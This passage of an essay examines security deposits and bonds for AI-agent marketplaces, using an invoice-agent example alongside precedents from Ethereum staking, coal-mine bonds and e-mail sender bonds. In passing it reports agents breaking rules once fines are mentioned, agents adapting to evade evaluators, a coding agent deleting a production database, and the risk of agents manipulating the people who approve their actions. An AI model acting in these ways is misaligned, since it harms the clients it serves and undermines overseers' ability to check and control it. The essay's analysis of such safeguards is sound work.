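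For the invoice agent, the marketplace should pay the client's proved loss first. It could offer up to 10 percent to an outside reporter and raise the bond to $9,440 to offset that reward. Destroying any remaining penalty is safer than letting the marketplace or the evaluator keep it.

### Signs of a short wait or a staged report

An assessor can check whether the waiting period is long enough by comparing the dates of thefts with the dates of complaints. A cluster of complaints just before the deadline suggests that others arrive too late. The marketplace should record late complaints even when it can no longer pay them, or it will underestimate how long clients take to discover thefts. The assessor should also look closely at operators that request their bonds back shortly after serving an unusually large client.

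Staged reports tend to arrive quickly, sometimes before the client could have known about the loss. The reporter may have no other cases, or may send the reward to a wallet connected to the operator. If a convicted operator posts a new bond within days of the reporter being paid, the assessor should find out where the money for the bond came from.

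## Checking the design against deposit schemes already in use

The figures for the invoice agent are invented, so they cannot show whether deposits work. Older schemes offer some evidence, because people posted real money in them and sometimes lost it. In each case it matters whether an offence was easy to prove, whether the stake exceeded the gain from cheating, and whether an offender could return under a new name.

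### Ethereum's validators

Ethereum keeps a complete public record of its penalties. A validator locks up at least 32 ETH and loses part of it for signing contradictory messages, such as two different blocks for the same 12-second slot. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (Grandjean, Heimbach and Wattenhofer, 2023) counts 248 penalties in total from the start of staking on 1 December 2020 to 15 May 2023, 230 for contradictory votes and 18 for contradictory blocks. By then, 572,497 validators were active. In 81 percent of cases, the penalty came within ten slots, or two minutes, of the offence.

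*Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking*, published by Consensys, reports that 414 validators had been slashed by February 2024, out of about 1,174,000 that had ever made a deposit. Consensys attributes all 414 cases to operating errors "as far as we know". The company runs validators, so it has an interest in making staking look safe, and two contradictory signatures don't show whether an operator meant to cheat. However, press reports on individual incidents agree with its explanation.

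In October 2023, Ethereum penalized 20 validators that the company Launchnodes was running for Lido, a service that stakes other people's ether. CryptoPotato's *Lido Finance Slashed For $30,000 On Ethereum After Staking Malfunction* gives the loss as 20.04 ETH, or about $30,900. The stakers had posted the deposit, but Launchnodes had made the mistake and paid them 25.663 ETH to cover the loss, downtime penalties and missed income.

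In September 2025, Ethereum penalized 39 validators in a single incident, which Cryptonewz (2025) also attributes to operators rather than an attack. One validator had 2,020 ETH at stake and reportedly lost about 0.3 ETH, although the basic penalty of 1/4,096 of the stake would be nearly 0.5 ETH. After the incident, Unlock Blockchain reported that fewer than 500 of 1.2 million validators had been penalized since 2020.

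By February 2024, Ethereum had penalized about one validator in 2,800. An operator with the same chance of losing an $8,500 bond would lose about $3 on average over its whole time in the market, which should reassure honest operators.

The figures are weaker evidence that stakes deter attacks. A validator acting alone has little to gain by contradicting itself, since reversing a settled block would cost attackers a third of all staked ether. Attackers may be able to avoid even that loss. *Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) shows that a large enough coalition could keep its own penalties out of the blockchain.

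An offender can come back by making another deposit under a new key. Until Ethereum opened withdrawals in April 2023, that took another 32 ETH. Afterwards, an owner who had lost 1 ETH could eventually withdraw the other 31, add 1 and start again. The deposit also doesn't limit how many identities one party can have. When Grandjean and colleagues grouped validators by who controlled them, they found 7,855 parties with a single validator and one party with 81,165, whose deposits came to about 2.6 million ETH.

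An incident in October 2026 involved a different kind of misconduct. Protos' *MetaMask unstakes $1.4B of ETH after validator rewards stolen* cites a security researcher who found that rewards from 18 validators in the staking service of MetaMask, Consensys's cryptocurrency wallet, had gone to the wrong account. The account had received less than $1,000, but MetaMask began to withdraw 17,000 validators with more than 523,000 ETH as a precaution. Consensys does not list sending a reward to the wrong account as a slashable offence, so the stakes did nothing to discourage it. Yet it resembles what a dishonest invoice agent would do much more closely than signing two blocks does.

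### Coal mines and companies that guaranteed themselves

American coal regulators collect deposits on a larger scale. Since 1977, federal law has required mine operators to restore the land they disturb and to provide a bond that pays for the work if they don't. *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, put the bonds in force in 2017 at about $10.2 billion. Surety companies guaranteed 76 percent of that sum, and cash or other collateral backed 12 percent. The remaining 12 percent was self-bonds, in which a company merely promises to pay from its own funds.

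Between July 2007 and June 2016, mine operators forfeited more than 450 bonds. The money covered the clean-up in 52 percent of cases and fell short in 22 percent, and regulators did not yet know the result in the other 26 percent. About three in ten bonds with a known result were therefore too small, even though the law ties each bond to the estimated cost of the work. Officials told GAO that a bond might fall short if the operator departed from the mining plan behind the estimate or caused unforeseen water pollution. Kentucky's formula had also left out costs such as moving equipment to the site.

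Regulators can raise a bond when the estimate changes, but by then the operator may be unable to pay. In 2014, Utah's regulator reviewed a mine with a $445,000 bond and asked for about $195,000 more. The operator, which had stopped mining in 2012 and filed for bankruptcy in 2013, never provided it. A marketplace for invoice agents should collect the larger bond before it lets an agent take on larger clients, while the operator still has a reason to pay.

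Estimates of what a failed company owes can remain wrong for years. Three bankrupt coal companies left a public fund responsible for paying benefits to miners with black lung disease. The Department of Labor first estimated the cost at $313 million to $325 million, but by January 2020 its estimate was $865 million, according to GAO.

Self-bonds are weakest when a regulator needs them, because the company that promised to pay has run out of money. A company with a record of solvency could qualify to self-bond if, for instance, its net worth was at least $10 million and its self-bonds totaled no more than a quarter of its net worth. But a state regulator might not know how much the company had already pledged in other states.

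Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, three of the country's largest coal companies, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. The federal mining regulator put their self-bonds at about $2 billion. *Now is the time to end self bonding*, from the campaign group Western Organization of Resource Councils (WORC), gives $2.3 billion. Insurance Journal's *U.S. to Hear Concerns Over Coal Mines’ Self-Bonding* (2016) gives roughly $3.6 billion, based on securities filings.

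In 2015, Wyoming ordered one operator to replace its $411 million self-bond, but the operator entered bankruptcy without doing so. The state let it keep mining without a valid bond, reasoning that a company with income was more likely to restore the land. In return, Wyoming received a priority claim of $61 million, about 15 percent of the self-bond, if the company went into liquidation. The operator replaced the self-bond about 17 months after the order.

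By October 2017, the three companies had completed their reorganization plans and had replaced their self-bonds or were likely to do so. The public seems to have avoided a very large bill only because the companies could still find other guarantees after going bankrupt. McKim (2018) reports that, by WORC's count, the use of self-bonds fell by 78 percent between 2015 and 2018. GAO recommended that Congress consider abolishing self-bonds.

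Outside guarantors can fail too. In Alabama, a surety company that had guaranteed $760,000 for four mines became insolvent, and by May 2017 the state had collected only $127,000. Alaska had received nothing from a $150,000 bond because the surety company had gone bankrupt.

If a marketplace for agents let a large AI company guarantee its own agents from its balance sheet, it would be accepting a self-bond. The marketplace might also become as reluctant as Wyoming to suspend an operator that no longer met the rules, particularly one that brought in much of its business.

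### Bonded Sender

Coal bonds run into millions of dollars, and an inspector can see whether anyone has replanted the land. Bonded Sender, a scheme that the e-mail company IronPort Systems ran in the early 2000s for businesses that sent bulk mail, relied on much smaller deposits and on complaints from the public. A sender posted a bond, and participating mail providers let its messages past their spam filters.

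In May 2004, IronPort's Bonded Sender charged senders $20 for each complaint above a threshold of one per million messages (Roberts, 2004, *How Microsoft's Deal with Ironport's Bonded Sender Affects Bulk Emailers*). IronPort donated the money to a foundation, so nobody could collect it by making a false complaint.

| Sender | Fees in the first year | Bond | Penalties that would use up the bond |
|---|---|---|---|
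| Nonprofit, up to 1 million messages a month | $375 | $250 | 13 |
| Business, 5 million messages a month | $2,750 | $1,000 | 50 |
| Business, unlimited messages | $11,250 | At least $4,000 | 200 or more |

Each of these senders paid more in nonrefundable fees than it posted as a bond, so the scheme charged more for joining than for misbehaving. The deposits may once have been far larger, since Internet News' *NAI Links With IronPort's Bonded Sender Program* (2003) reported a minimum of $50,000 seven months earlier.

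By itself, a $1,000 bond might not have stopped a spammer. Suppose, for illustration, that one message in 100,000 led to a sale with a profit of $50. Five million messages would then bring in $2,500. But to get onto the list, a company also had to show a history of good sending behavior, based on feedback from recipients (Microsoft, 2004). TRUSTe, a privacy organization, certified the company and kept monitoring complaints. A spammer that lost its place would have had to build another good history before it could pay to rejoin.

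Roberts mentions e-mail services that posted the bond for client companies and managed their mail within the scheme. This arrangement weakens the deterrent for the client, as when an insurer posts the invoice agent's bond, unless the service charges the client for the penalties the client incurs.

About 50 companies had joined by May 2004, including Amazon. Microsoft adopted the scheme permanently after a five-month test that MediaPost describes as promising. According to Roberts, the Microsoft deal brought the scheme's coverage to 230 million mailboxes. ClickZ's *Return Path Acquires Bonded Sender* later reported that 35,000 corporate domains were consulting the list. The size of the bonds is known, and Roberts gives the charge per complaint but not how often senders paid it, so we can't tell how much breaking the rules cost them.

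The scheme's later history shows how a penalty can disappear while people still rely on it. In September 2008, Scheidell complained to the developers of SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, that it gave bonded senders too much credit (*too many FP's for RCVD_IN_BSP_TRUSTED*, 2008). One developer replied that the whole point of the scheme was that recipients could complain and the sender would lose real money. Others then looked for a way to complain but found none, because the old complaint address now led to a marketing page. By February 2009, the scheme's new owner had set up an address for reports.

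There may no longer have been any bonds to forfeit. Gold Lasso, an e-mail marketing company, had written on its blog that Return Path was replacing the "not so popular" scheme with a scoring system that mail providers would pay for.

Tests that the SpamAssassin developers ran at the time suggest that the listed senders mostly behaved well. In one large set of messages, about 1.6 percent of the legitimate mail came from listed senders, compared with 0.0004 percent of the spam. The screening could account for all of this difference, because companies that already had a good history might have sent little spam even without a bond.

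### Illegal markets whose owners kept the money

On illegal online markets, the greatest danger often came from whoever held the deposits. *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (2017) describes Agora, where sellers paid a fee of about $500 to open an account. When Agora's administrators took it offline in August 2015, they returned the funds of buyers and sellers. Its competitor Evolution had closed suddenly five months earlier, and its administrators had kept everything in escrow. (This was the $34 million theft mentioned earlier.)

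Such exit scams, in which the owners of a market disappear with their users' money, were common. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) covers 31 markets, of which 24 had closed. Twelve of those ended in exit scams, the police raided nine, and the administrators closed three voluntarily. *Counterfeits on Darknet Markets* (2022) names five markets that ended in exit scams, including Evolution, and explains that the owners had full control over customers' deposits. In some markets they also controlled the escrow service, which increased the amount they could take.

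The deterrence condition also applies to the holder of the bonds. Suppose 1,000 operators each deposit $8,500 with the owner of a marketplace for invoice agents. The owner could steal $8.5 million. Each operator does 50 jobs a month at $100, and the owner takes a 5 percent commission, or $250,000 a month in total. At a discount rate of 1 percent a month, that income is worth $25 million before expenses, so the owner does better by staying honest. But if there is a 5 percent chance each month that the police will close the market, the future commissions are worth only about $4 million, which is less than the owner would gain by stealing the bonds.

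A lawful marketplace faces the same temptation when its business is failing. It can remove the temptation by leaving the bonds with a regulated bank, or in a smart contract that its owners cannot empty. If it uses a smart contract, an assessor should find out who can change the code.

Sellers who lost their deposits in an exit scam could still take their reputations to another market. *A large-scale longitudinal structured dataset of the dark web cryptomarket Evolution (2014-2015)* (2023) records the sales that sellers had made on other markets, some of which Evolution listed as verified. It also records their public encryption keys, which would let sellers show that they were the same people as before.

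None of this shows whether the $500 made Agora's sellers more honest, particularly since it was a fee and not a bond.

### Newcomers on Taobao

Lawful marketplaces also take deposits from sellers. Taobao, a large Chinese marketplace, has a guarantee program that can pay wronged buyers from money sellers have put up. But the best evidence from Taobao is about reputation, not the effect of the deposit.

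*Losing to Win* (2013) followed a large random sample of Taobao's sellers over time. Reputation substantially helped established sellers, but not new ones to the same extent. New sellers tried to build a reputation by holding sales and switching to other kinds of products, and some may have spent too much on this to survive.

A seller that cheats and returns under a new name would have to go through the same lean period, which adds to the deterrent. But honest newcomers go through it too, as they do with Friedman and Resnick's dues. Requiring a deposit as well takes money from sellers when they have the least to spare.

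### Agent marketplaces

Some of the agent schemes described earlier, such as AgentBond, were still on test networks, so they had no live market in which to apply their penalty rules.

OKX, Olas and Virtuals also run agent marketplaces that use stakes, though at OKX the evaluators post them. An operator can learn from their rules what it might lose. To compare these marketplaces with Ethereum or the coal regulators, an assessor would need the number and value of jobs, the claims clients filed, the penalties that followed, and the amounts actually collected. It would also help to know how many penalized operators or evaluators came back under another name.

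The total value of tokens staked in a marketplace is a poor substitute for these figures. People may stake tokens to earn rewards without running an agent, and their money then does not deter any operator from stealing. A total of zero penalties would also need an explanation, because it may mean that people could not work out how to complain. Bonded Sender's recipients had trouble even finding out where to do so.

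### How far the older cases apply to AI agents

| Who could cheat | Was the offence easy to prove? | Did the stake exceed the gain? | Could the offender return under a new name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum validators | Yes, from two signatures | Probably for a validator acting alone, but uncertain for a large coalition | Yes, with another deposit |
| Coal-mine operators | Yes, by inspection, though the cost could take years to establish | Not always: three in ten forfeited bonds with a known result were too small | The mine stayed where it was, but the company could go bankrupt |
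| Bulk e-mailers | Only from complaints | Unknown | Only after building another good sending history |
| Owners of illegal markets | Yes, but victims had no court to turn to | No, they held other people's money | Probably, since they were anonymous |

No scheme in the table does well on all three tests. Ethereum's technology is the most similar to an agent marketplace's, but its verdicts are fast and reliable because two signatures can prove the offence. The invoice agent's offences are more like those of a mine operator or a bulk e-mailer, because somebody has to find out what happened outside the computer.

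AI agents are also easy to copy, and copying leads to honest mistakes as well as fraud. Chung and Liu-Zhang note that operators are often penalized on Ethereum because they run several copies of the validator software with the same key. The copies do not coordinate, so they can sign contradictory messages. If the invoice agent's operator restarted it after a crash while the first copy was still working, the two copies might pay the same bill. A marketplace could prevent this by letting only one copy at a time use an agent's payment account.

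To guard against deliberate copying, a marketplace can follow Ethereum in requiring a separate stake for every identity and limiting how many new identities can enter each day. In mid-May 2023, Ethereum was admitting 1,800 validators a day while 48,903 were waiting, so a newcomer had to wait more than 26 days. A daily limit would stop an operator from introducing a thousand copies of an agent overnight, although honest newcomers would have to wait too.

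Speed is a harder problem, because the agent can complete many jobs before its victims notice a theft. The invoice agent does about 50 jobs a month, and an unpaid supplier may wait 30 days before sending a reminder. In that time, a dishonest operator could divert $500,000 from 50 clients. With p at 0.8 and a record worth $4,000, the bond would have to be $621,000 to deter this.

The marketplace could instead count a payment as finished only when the supplier confirms it, and limit the agent to $10,000 in unconfirmed payments at a time. The $8,500 bond would then be enough again. But if suppliers took two days to confirm, the agent could do only 15 jobs a month. Raising the limit to $40,000 would let it do all 50, but would require a $46,000 bond, which costs $460 a month to lock up. If the suppliers' software could confirm each payment within half a day, the agent could do all 50 jobs with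 the $10,000 limit and the $8,500 bond.

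## Deciding whether to require a deposit

The limit on unconfirmed payments protected the invoice agent's clients far more cheaply than a $621,000 bond would have, so a marketplace has to decide whether it needs a deposit at all. Some researchers would require one, at least for certain kinds of work.

### Two proposals for compulsory bonds

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind are concerned that many specialized agents could together do what none of them can do alone, and might even reach human-level general intelligence as a group. They propose confining such agents to a supervised market. To enter, an agent needs a cryptographic identity tied to its owner's verified legal identity, and any agents it helps create are tied to that owner too. Before accepting a high-consequence task, the agent must put a bond in escrow. If an independent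 AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the bond goes automatically to the harmed party or to an insurance pool.

The bond is a small part of a framework with 27 groups of measures. Tomašev and colleagues expect no single measure to be enough, and they do not specify how large the bond should be.

Eric Alston of the University of Wyoming addresses a harder case in *Whom Do You Sue?* (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents*, 2026). A lawsuit needs a defendant whom the victim can find and who can pay. Alston argues that some agents will have no such person behind them, because the operator is anonymous, has no money or lives beyond the reach of the courts. In other cases, many individually harmless agents do damage together. Suppose 500 invoice agents react to the same rumor and each withdraw $10,000 from a small payment company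 within a minute. The company runs out of cash and suppliers go unpaid, although no agent broke a rule.

Under Alston's scheme, an agent cannot get a credential without a bond, and the venue where it trades holds the money. Defined events automatically trigger forfeiture of the bond, and the offender also loses the credential. The scheme also covers outsiders harmed by the interaction of many agents. Alston finds precedents for each of these features but no earlier proposal for AI agents that combines them.

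The bond's size matters much more in Alston's core cases, where the bond is all the victim will ever get, than in DeepMind's market, where the victim can still sue a known owner for whatever the bond does not cover. Alston also expects a bond to influence an agent directly, because it takes resources that the agent controls. The results of the experiments with fines and penalties described earlier are too mixed to rely on this effect.

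### Why Alston names no optimal bond

The deterrence condition gives an exact bond amount, but Alston deliberately doesn't specify one. He argues that an agent, or the process that deploys it, will take any penalty rule into account when optimizing, and that agents adapt to rules faster and more completely than people usually do. Suppose a marketplace sets the invoice agent's bond at $8,500 because it can prove 80 percent of thefts. Operators then learn which diversions the evaluators miss, and p falls to 0.5. The bond should now be $16,000, but raising it may start another round of adaptation.

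Alston instead sets out the options for triggers, holding the money and human discretion. He regards lasting differences between marketplaces as beneficial, but his own earlier research gives some reason to doubt this. Alston, Lehr and Bugge (2025), in *Automated Penalty Institutions on Staked Blockchain Networks*, compared penalties on the largest staked networks. They attributed the differences partly to each network's needs, but also to chance, imitation, and cases where having some rule mattered more than which rule it was. A marketplace that copies another's bond may therefore be copying terms that were set by chance.

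The marketplace still has to set the size of the deposit. The condition S ≥ G/p − V is a reasonable starting point, provided that the marketplace remeasures p, for instance with planted thefts, whenever it changes its rules.

### The law in late 2026

No country appears to have required bonds for AI agents by late 2026. In the United States, most of the debate was about who should pay after an agent has done harm. According to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Members of Congress had several bills in progress:

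- The AI Agent Accountability Act would make operators liable if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards (MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* gives the details).
- The CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported.
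- A House bill would set security standards for AI agents, according to Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*.
- A draft AI AGENT Act would create a federal registry of trusted agents and require agents to act in the user's interest, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*.

None of these reports mentions a compulsory bond. The registry comes closest to Alston's credential, because a government could later require a bond for registration.

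An operator may still have to post a bond under rules that have nothing to do with AI. Hua, Peng and colleagues note that performance bonds are common in construction and government procurement, so an operator that wins a public contract might need one whether it uses software or human staff. Pearson explains in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* that AI agents cannot legally hold assets, so the agent could not post the bond in its own name.

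### Who gets shut out

A deposit can keep out the people it was meant to let in. American courts set bail so that defendants can go free before trial, but according to *Asymmetric Subsidies and Bail Crisis*, about half a million people are in pretrial detention on any given day. For most of them, a court has set bail and would release them if it were paid.

The same bond also costs a poor operator more than a rich one. A large company that could earn 5 percent a year elsewhere gives up about $35 a month on an $8,500 bond. A small operator that borrows the money at 3 percent a month pays $255 a month, more than the extra $250 a good record brings in. Pearson compares capital requirements to a tax and warns that a very high one drives activity elsewhere. If American banks had to meet an 80 percent capital requirement, much of their lending would move to less regulated firms. Agents could likewise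 move to marketplaces that require no deposit.

The best reply is that newcomers already lose income because they are unknown. Without a bond, a new invoice agent may wait a year and a half for the clients who bring in that extra $250 a month. If a $12,500 bond wins those clients at once, an operator with a lock-up cost of 1 percent a month pays $125 a month and gains $125 after that cost. An operator borrowing at 3 percent a month pays $375 and loses $125, so the reply holds only for operators who can raise money cheaply.

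A marketplace can help the others by letting them choose a lower limit instead of a full bond. An agent that handles at most $500 at a time needs a bond of only $625, even if its record is worth nothing yet. That bond costs about $19 a month at a rate of 3 percent. The limit has to apply to the operator as a whole rather than to each agent, because an operator with twenty new agents limited to $500 each could otherwise steal $10,000.

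Broughel, in *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, accepts that such rules burden honest participants and miss some cheats, but would judge a scheme by whether it improves behavior at the margin. A marketplace can apply this test by comparing thefts and new registrations before and after it introduces a bond. If registrations fall sharply and thefts do not, the bond is probably excluding honest operators.

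### When a penalty becomes a price

In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini described an experiment at ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. For four weeks they only counted the parents who collected their children late. Six of the centers then began fining parents 10 shekels (roughly $3) for being at least ten minutes late, on top of the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. Lateness at those six centers about doubled over the following weeks, while the other four had no such rise. The centers dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, but lateness stayed high.

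Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine turned the teacher's time into something they could buy. Or they may not have known what would happen if they were late, and learned from the fine that the consequences were minor. An operator could react in either way. The second explanation could apply even to software that feels no guilt, because it could learn the worst possible consequence from a published penalty.

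The study is limited evidence because it covered only ten centers and one small fine, and it tested parents rather than companies or AI agents. But some of the agents in the purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues reacted similarly, breaking a rule more often once their instructions mentioned a small fine.

Suppose the marketplace deducts $10 from the invoice agent's bond each time the agent pays a supplier late. The operator can earn about $33 by holding a client's $10,000 for an extra ten days at 1 percent a month. It would then make sense for the operator to treat the $10 as the cost of a cheap loan and pay every supplier late.

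Even if operators treat a penalty as a price, it still deters them if it is high enough. Few would commit a $10,000 theft for an expected loss of $12,500. The danger is mainly in small penalties for repeated offences. A marketplace can set these penalties above the gain from the offence and suspend operators that keep offending, even if they pay. If late payments rise after a marketplace introduces a penalty for them, and operators pay the penalty promptly and never contest it, they have probably started to treat it as a fee.

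### Harm larger than any bond

A bond large enough to cover a catastrophe would be too expensive to finance. If an agent could cause a $500 million blackout, locking up that sum at 5 percent would cost $25 million a year. This is a problem for a rule that requires bonds before high-consequence tasks, because a bond is likely to cover the smallest share of the harm from those tasks.

Many serious failures are also unintended. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues mention a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a production database, and another agent that mistakenly deleted the emails of a director working on AI alignment at Meta. Nobody stood to gain from either deletion, so there was no temptation for a bond to counter. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) distinguishes compensation, which deals with the consequences of a failure, from a safety proof, which concerns whether the failure can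 happen at all.

Defenders of bonds can answer that no safeguard covers everything. Tomašev and colleagues present their bond as one of many safeguards, along with separation from critical infrastructure. That argument supports adding a bond to a system that is already hard to break, but it is a poor reason to give an agent dangerous access just because its operator has posted a bond.

### Forfeiture without a hearing

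Automatic forfeiture is quick and does not depend on finding the operator, but it takes money from people who may have done nothing wrong and have had no chance to explain. This problem is worst for the collective harms that Alston wants to cover. If withdrawals by 500 agents together bring down a payment company, a rule that takes every bond punishes 500 operators, each for an ordinary withdrawal.

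An AI overseer could consider the circumstances, but someone could also trick it. Tomašev and colleagues say AI judges should be protected from manipulation, come from independent bodies, and undergo strict performance assessments. Alston says human discretion is still necessary in places.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends naming the arbitrators, the standard of evidence and the cancellation period in advance for high-value commitments, but acknowledges that this works only at human speed. A marketplace can get most of the benefit of speed by freezing the bond immediately and deciding on forfeiture later. Software freezes the invoice agent's bond within seconds of a suspicious payment and stops new jobs, and a person hears the operator's side before any of the bond is forfeited. Losing three days of work costs the operator about $25 of the extra profit it earns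 from its record, compared with $8,500 for a wrongful forfeiture.

Freezing everyone under suspicion could still ruin operators whose business depends on constant availability. The marketplace should therefore publish how many freezes end without a penalty. If most do, the trigger for freezing is too sensitive.

### What a lawsuit can reach

A verified operator can lose more than its deposit. If the invoice agent's operator steals $40,000 and owns a $200,000 office, a court can order it to repay the full $40,000, whereas the $8,500 bond covers about a fifth of that. A court can also deal with misconduct that the marketplace's rules don't list.

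*The Phantom Agent* argues that existing doctrines of agency and corporate responsibility already attribute the conduct of AI systems to identifiable people, so courts may not need new law. Contracts can make it harder to tell which people are responsible. One large AI provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The operator of an invoice agent may therefore be unable to pass the cost of a faulty model on to the provider. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* suggests that the parties record before signing who accepts responsibility for each remaining risk.

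*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes making agents themselves easier to sue through legal entities called algorithmic corporations, or A-corps, and predicts that the agents behind them will respond rationally to liability. Each A-corp would have a certificate and a secret key, and whoever holds the key could act in its name. Pearson objects that the scheme assumes a human owner on record, and that whatever pays the penalty may not be the combination of model, code and memory that made the decision.

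Lawsuits are of little use against an operator that is anonymous or has no money. Identity checks help, but Broughel notes that people can forge identities and hide behind empty companies. A lawsuit can also cost more than a business such as a bakery has lost. AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* describes a paper predicting that resolving agents' disputes in court will be costly and unpredictable. AAA-ICDR sells arbitration, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The concern is still plausible for a $10,000 claim.

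A lighter check is "proof of personhood", which establishes only that each account belongs to a different person. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) recommends it as a defense against bots that drain schemes meant for people. It would make Sybil identities harder to create and would not tie up anyone's money, but it would not show that the person is honest or that the agent is competent.

### Limits that depend on tests

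Limiting what an agent can do prevents harm even if the agent has no interest in money, whereas a bond only gives someone a reason to avoid harm. The simplest limits apply to single actions. *Acting with AI* (2026) would require an agent to describe any high-risk step and get the user's approval before taking it, and also recommends spending caps and trial runs. Approval becomes less reliable as requests multiply, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that a capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people approving its actions.

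Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, proposes broader limits that depend on tests of the agent. One test measures whether it follows constraints, another whether it resists false information, and a third whether it adjusts its behavior in ethical dilemmas. Each score corresponds to a tier with its own budget, and the agent gets the lowest of its three tiers. The scores also shrink over time:

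effective score = e^(−λt) × tested score,

where t is the time since the test and λ is the rate of decay.

Suppose a score of 0.5 allows a budget of $1,000, 0.7 allows $10,000, and 0.85 allows $50,000. An invoice agent that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.72 gets the $10,000 budget, because its lowest score sets the limit. If scores decay at a rate λ of 0.01 per month, the lowest falls just below 0.7 after three months, and the agent's budget drops to $1,000 until someone tests it again. Changing the model cancels the certificate, which guards against an operator running a different model under the old name. An agent may hand a task only to another agent that has qualified for it, and the agent that hands it over remains liable for the result.

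Such tests can screen out an incompetent agent before it harms anyone, which a deposit cannot do, but a thief could pass them by using an excellent model. Baxi's proof that the scheme limits "economic exposure" covers only the total penalties in the agent's contracts, not the damage the agent could do. An agent whose contracts carry $1,000 in penalties might still hold the password to a $1 million account, so the marketplace has to enforce the limit on the account itself.

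### Better ratings and exclusion

Better analysis of payment records can help a client choose a good agent without a deposit. One example is the payment-path method of Ramji and colleagues. If a bakery and a printer both pay a translation service, and the printer also pays an invoice agent, the invoice agent gains standing with the bakery. An impostor seeking the same link has to spend real money at the translation service.

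For 23.6 percent of buyers, the method's top-ranked new provider was the one the buyer chose next, compared with 3.7 percent when providers were ranked by number of customers. A deposit does not help buyers choose between providers in this way, since a bad translator can post the same bond as a good one. However, the method assumes that the impostor does not own any provider the buyer already uses, and it cannot help a bakery that has never paid an agent.

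It also gives little protection against a large theft. At the earlier manipulation cost of 20 percent of the buyer's spending, an impostor could pay about $40 to mislead a bakery that had spent $200, and then steal $10,000. Removing suspicious ratings has a limit too. Xiong and colleagues found that it left many agents with no rating.

Exclusion can prevent further offences by an offender whom a fine would not deter. Pearson discusses a strong version in which compliant companies, including those that rent out computing power, refuse to serve unregistered agents. This works only if offenders cannot get new identities and most suppliers cooperate. Agents could still run on privately owned computers, and excluding an operator does not compensate the people it harmed.

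Exclusion can be partial. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that other agents reduce an offender's standing in proportion to a verified breach and restore it once the offender has put things right. According to the paper, nobody knows whether disapproval from other agents changes an agent's later conduct. Even if it doesn't, restricting an invoice agent to $500 jobs after it makes a duplicate payment reduces the damage it can do until its standing is restored.

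### Three decisions

| | Invoice agent | Free research assistant | Agent controlling part of a power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the harm bounded? | Yes, at $10,000 while the limit holds | Mostly, if it can only read and write text | No |
| Can someone prove it? | Usually, for a diverted payment | An invented source, yes; a poor summary, rarely | A skipped safeguard, yes; the cause of a blackout, not always |
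| Would anyone do it for gain? | Yes | Seldom | Seldom, but the contractor saves money by skipping checks |
| Can the victim find the operator? | Only if the marketplace verifies it | Yes, through its university | Yes, because the utility hired it |
| Deposit? | Yes, with a limit | No | Only for breaches of safeguards |

The invoice agent is well suited to a deposit. Locking up an $8,500 bond costs the operator $85 a month, which at 50 jobs a month is $1.70 per job, out of a $100 service charge. Verifying the operator is also worthwhile, but a bakery may never sue over $10,000, so the bond is still useful. The marketplace should first try to reduce what the operator can steal. If the client's bank paid only suppliers the client had approved, the worst theft might be a $2,000 overcharge by an accomplice on the list. Even if the marketplace could prove only 30 percent of such overcharges, a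 bond of about $2,700 would deter an operator whose record is worth $4,000 to it. If the operator were about to leave the market, the bond would have to be about $6,700.

Suppose a graduate student runs a free assistant that finds and summarizes scientific papers. At 1 percent a month, a $1,000 bond would cost the student $120 a year, and with no income to cover it, the student would probably close the service. The bond would also deter very little, because the student gains nothing from a bad summary and evaluators would disagree about what counts as one. Links to the original papers, published test results and a ban on access to users' accounts would protect readers better. The decision should change if the assistant begins to handle money or passwords, or if it makes paid recommendations, which would give the student a reason to mislead readers.

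Suppose the contractor running the power-grid agent can save $200,000 a year by skipping a safety check. The check reduces the yearly chance of a $500 million blackout from 0.5 percent to 0.1 percent, so it prevents an expected $2 million of harm a year. If the contractor loses a $1 million bond only after a blackout, doing the check reduces its expected loss by just $4,000 a year. If it instead loses the bond whenever an inspector finds the check missing, and inspectors find half of such cases, the expected penalty for skipping the check is $500,000, which is more than the $200,000 saved.

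A bond gives the contractor a reason to maintain the safeguards, but it cannot replace them. The utility should keep the agent off the open internet, let it change only a few settings within fixed ranges, and require a person to approve anything irreversible. Liability and insurance can cover part of the remaining loss. If the contractor cannot show that the staff can stop the agent and run the grid by hand, the utility should refuse access, however large the bond.
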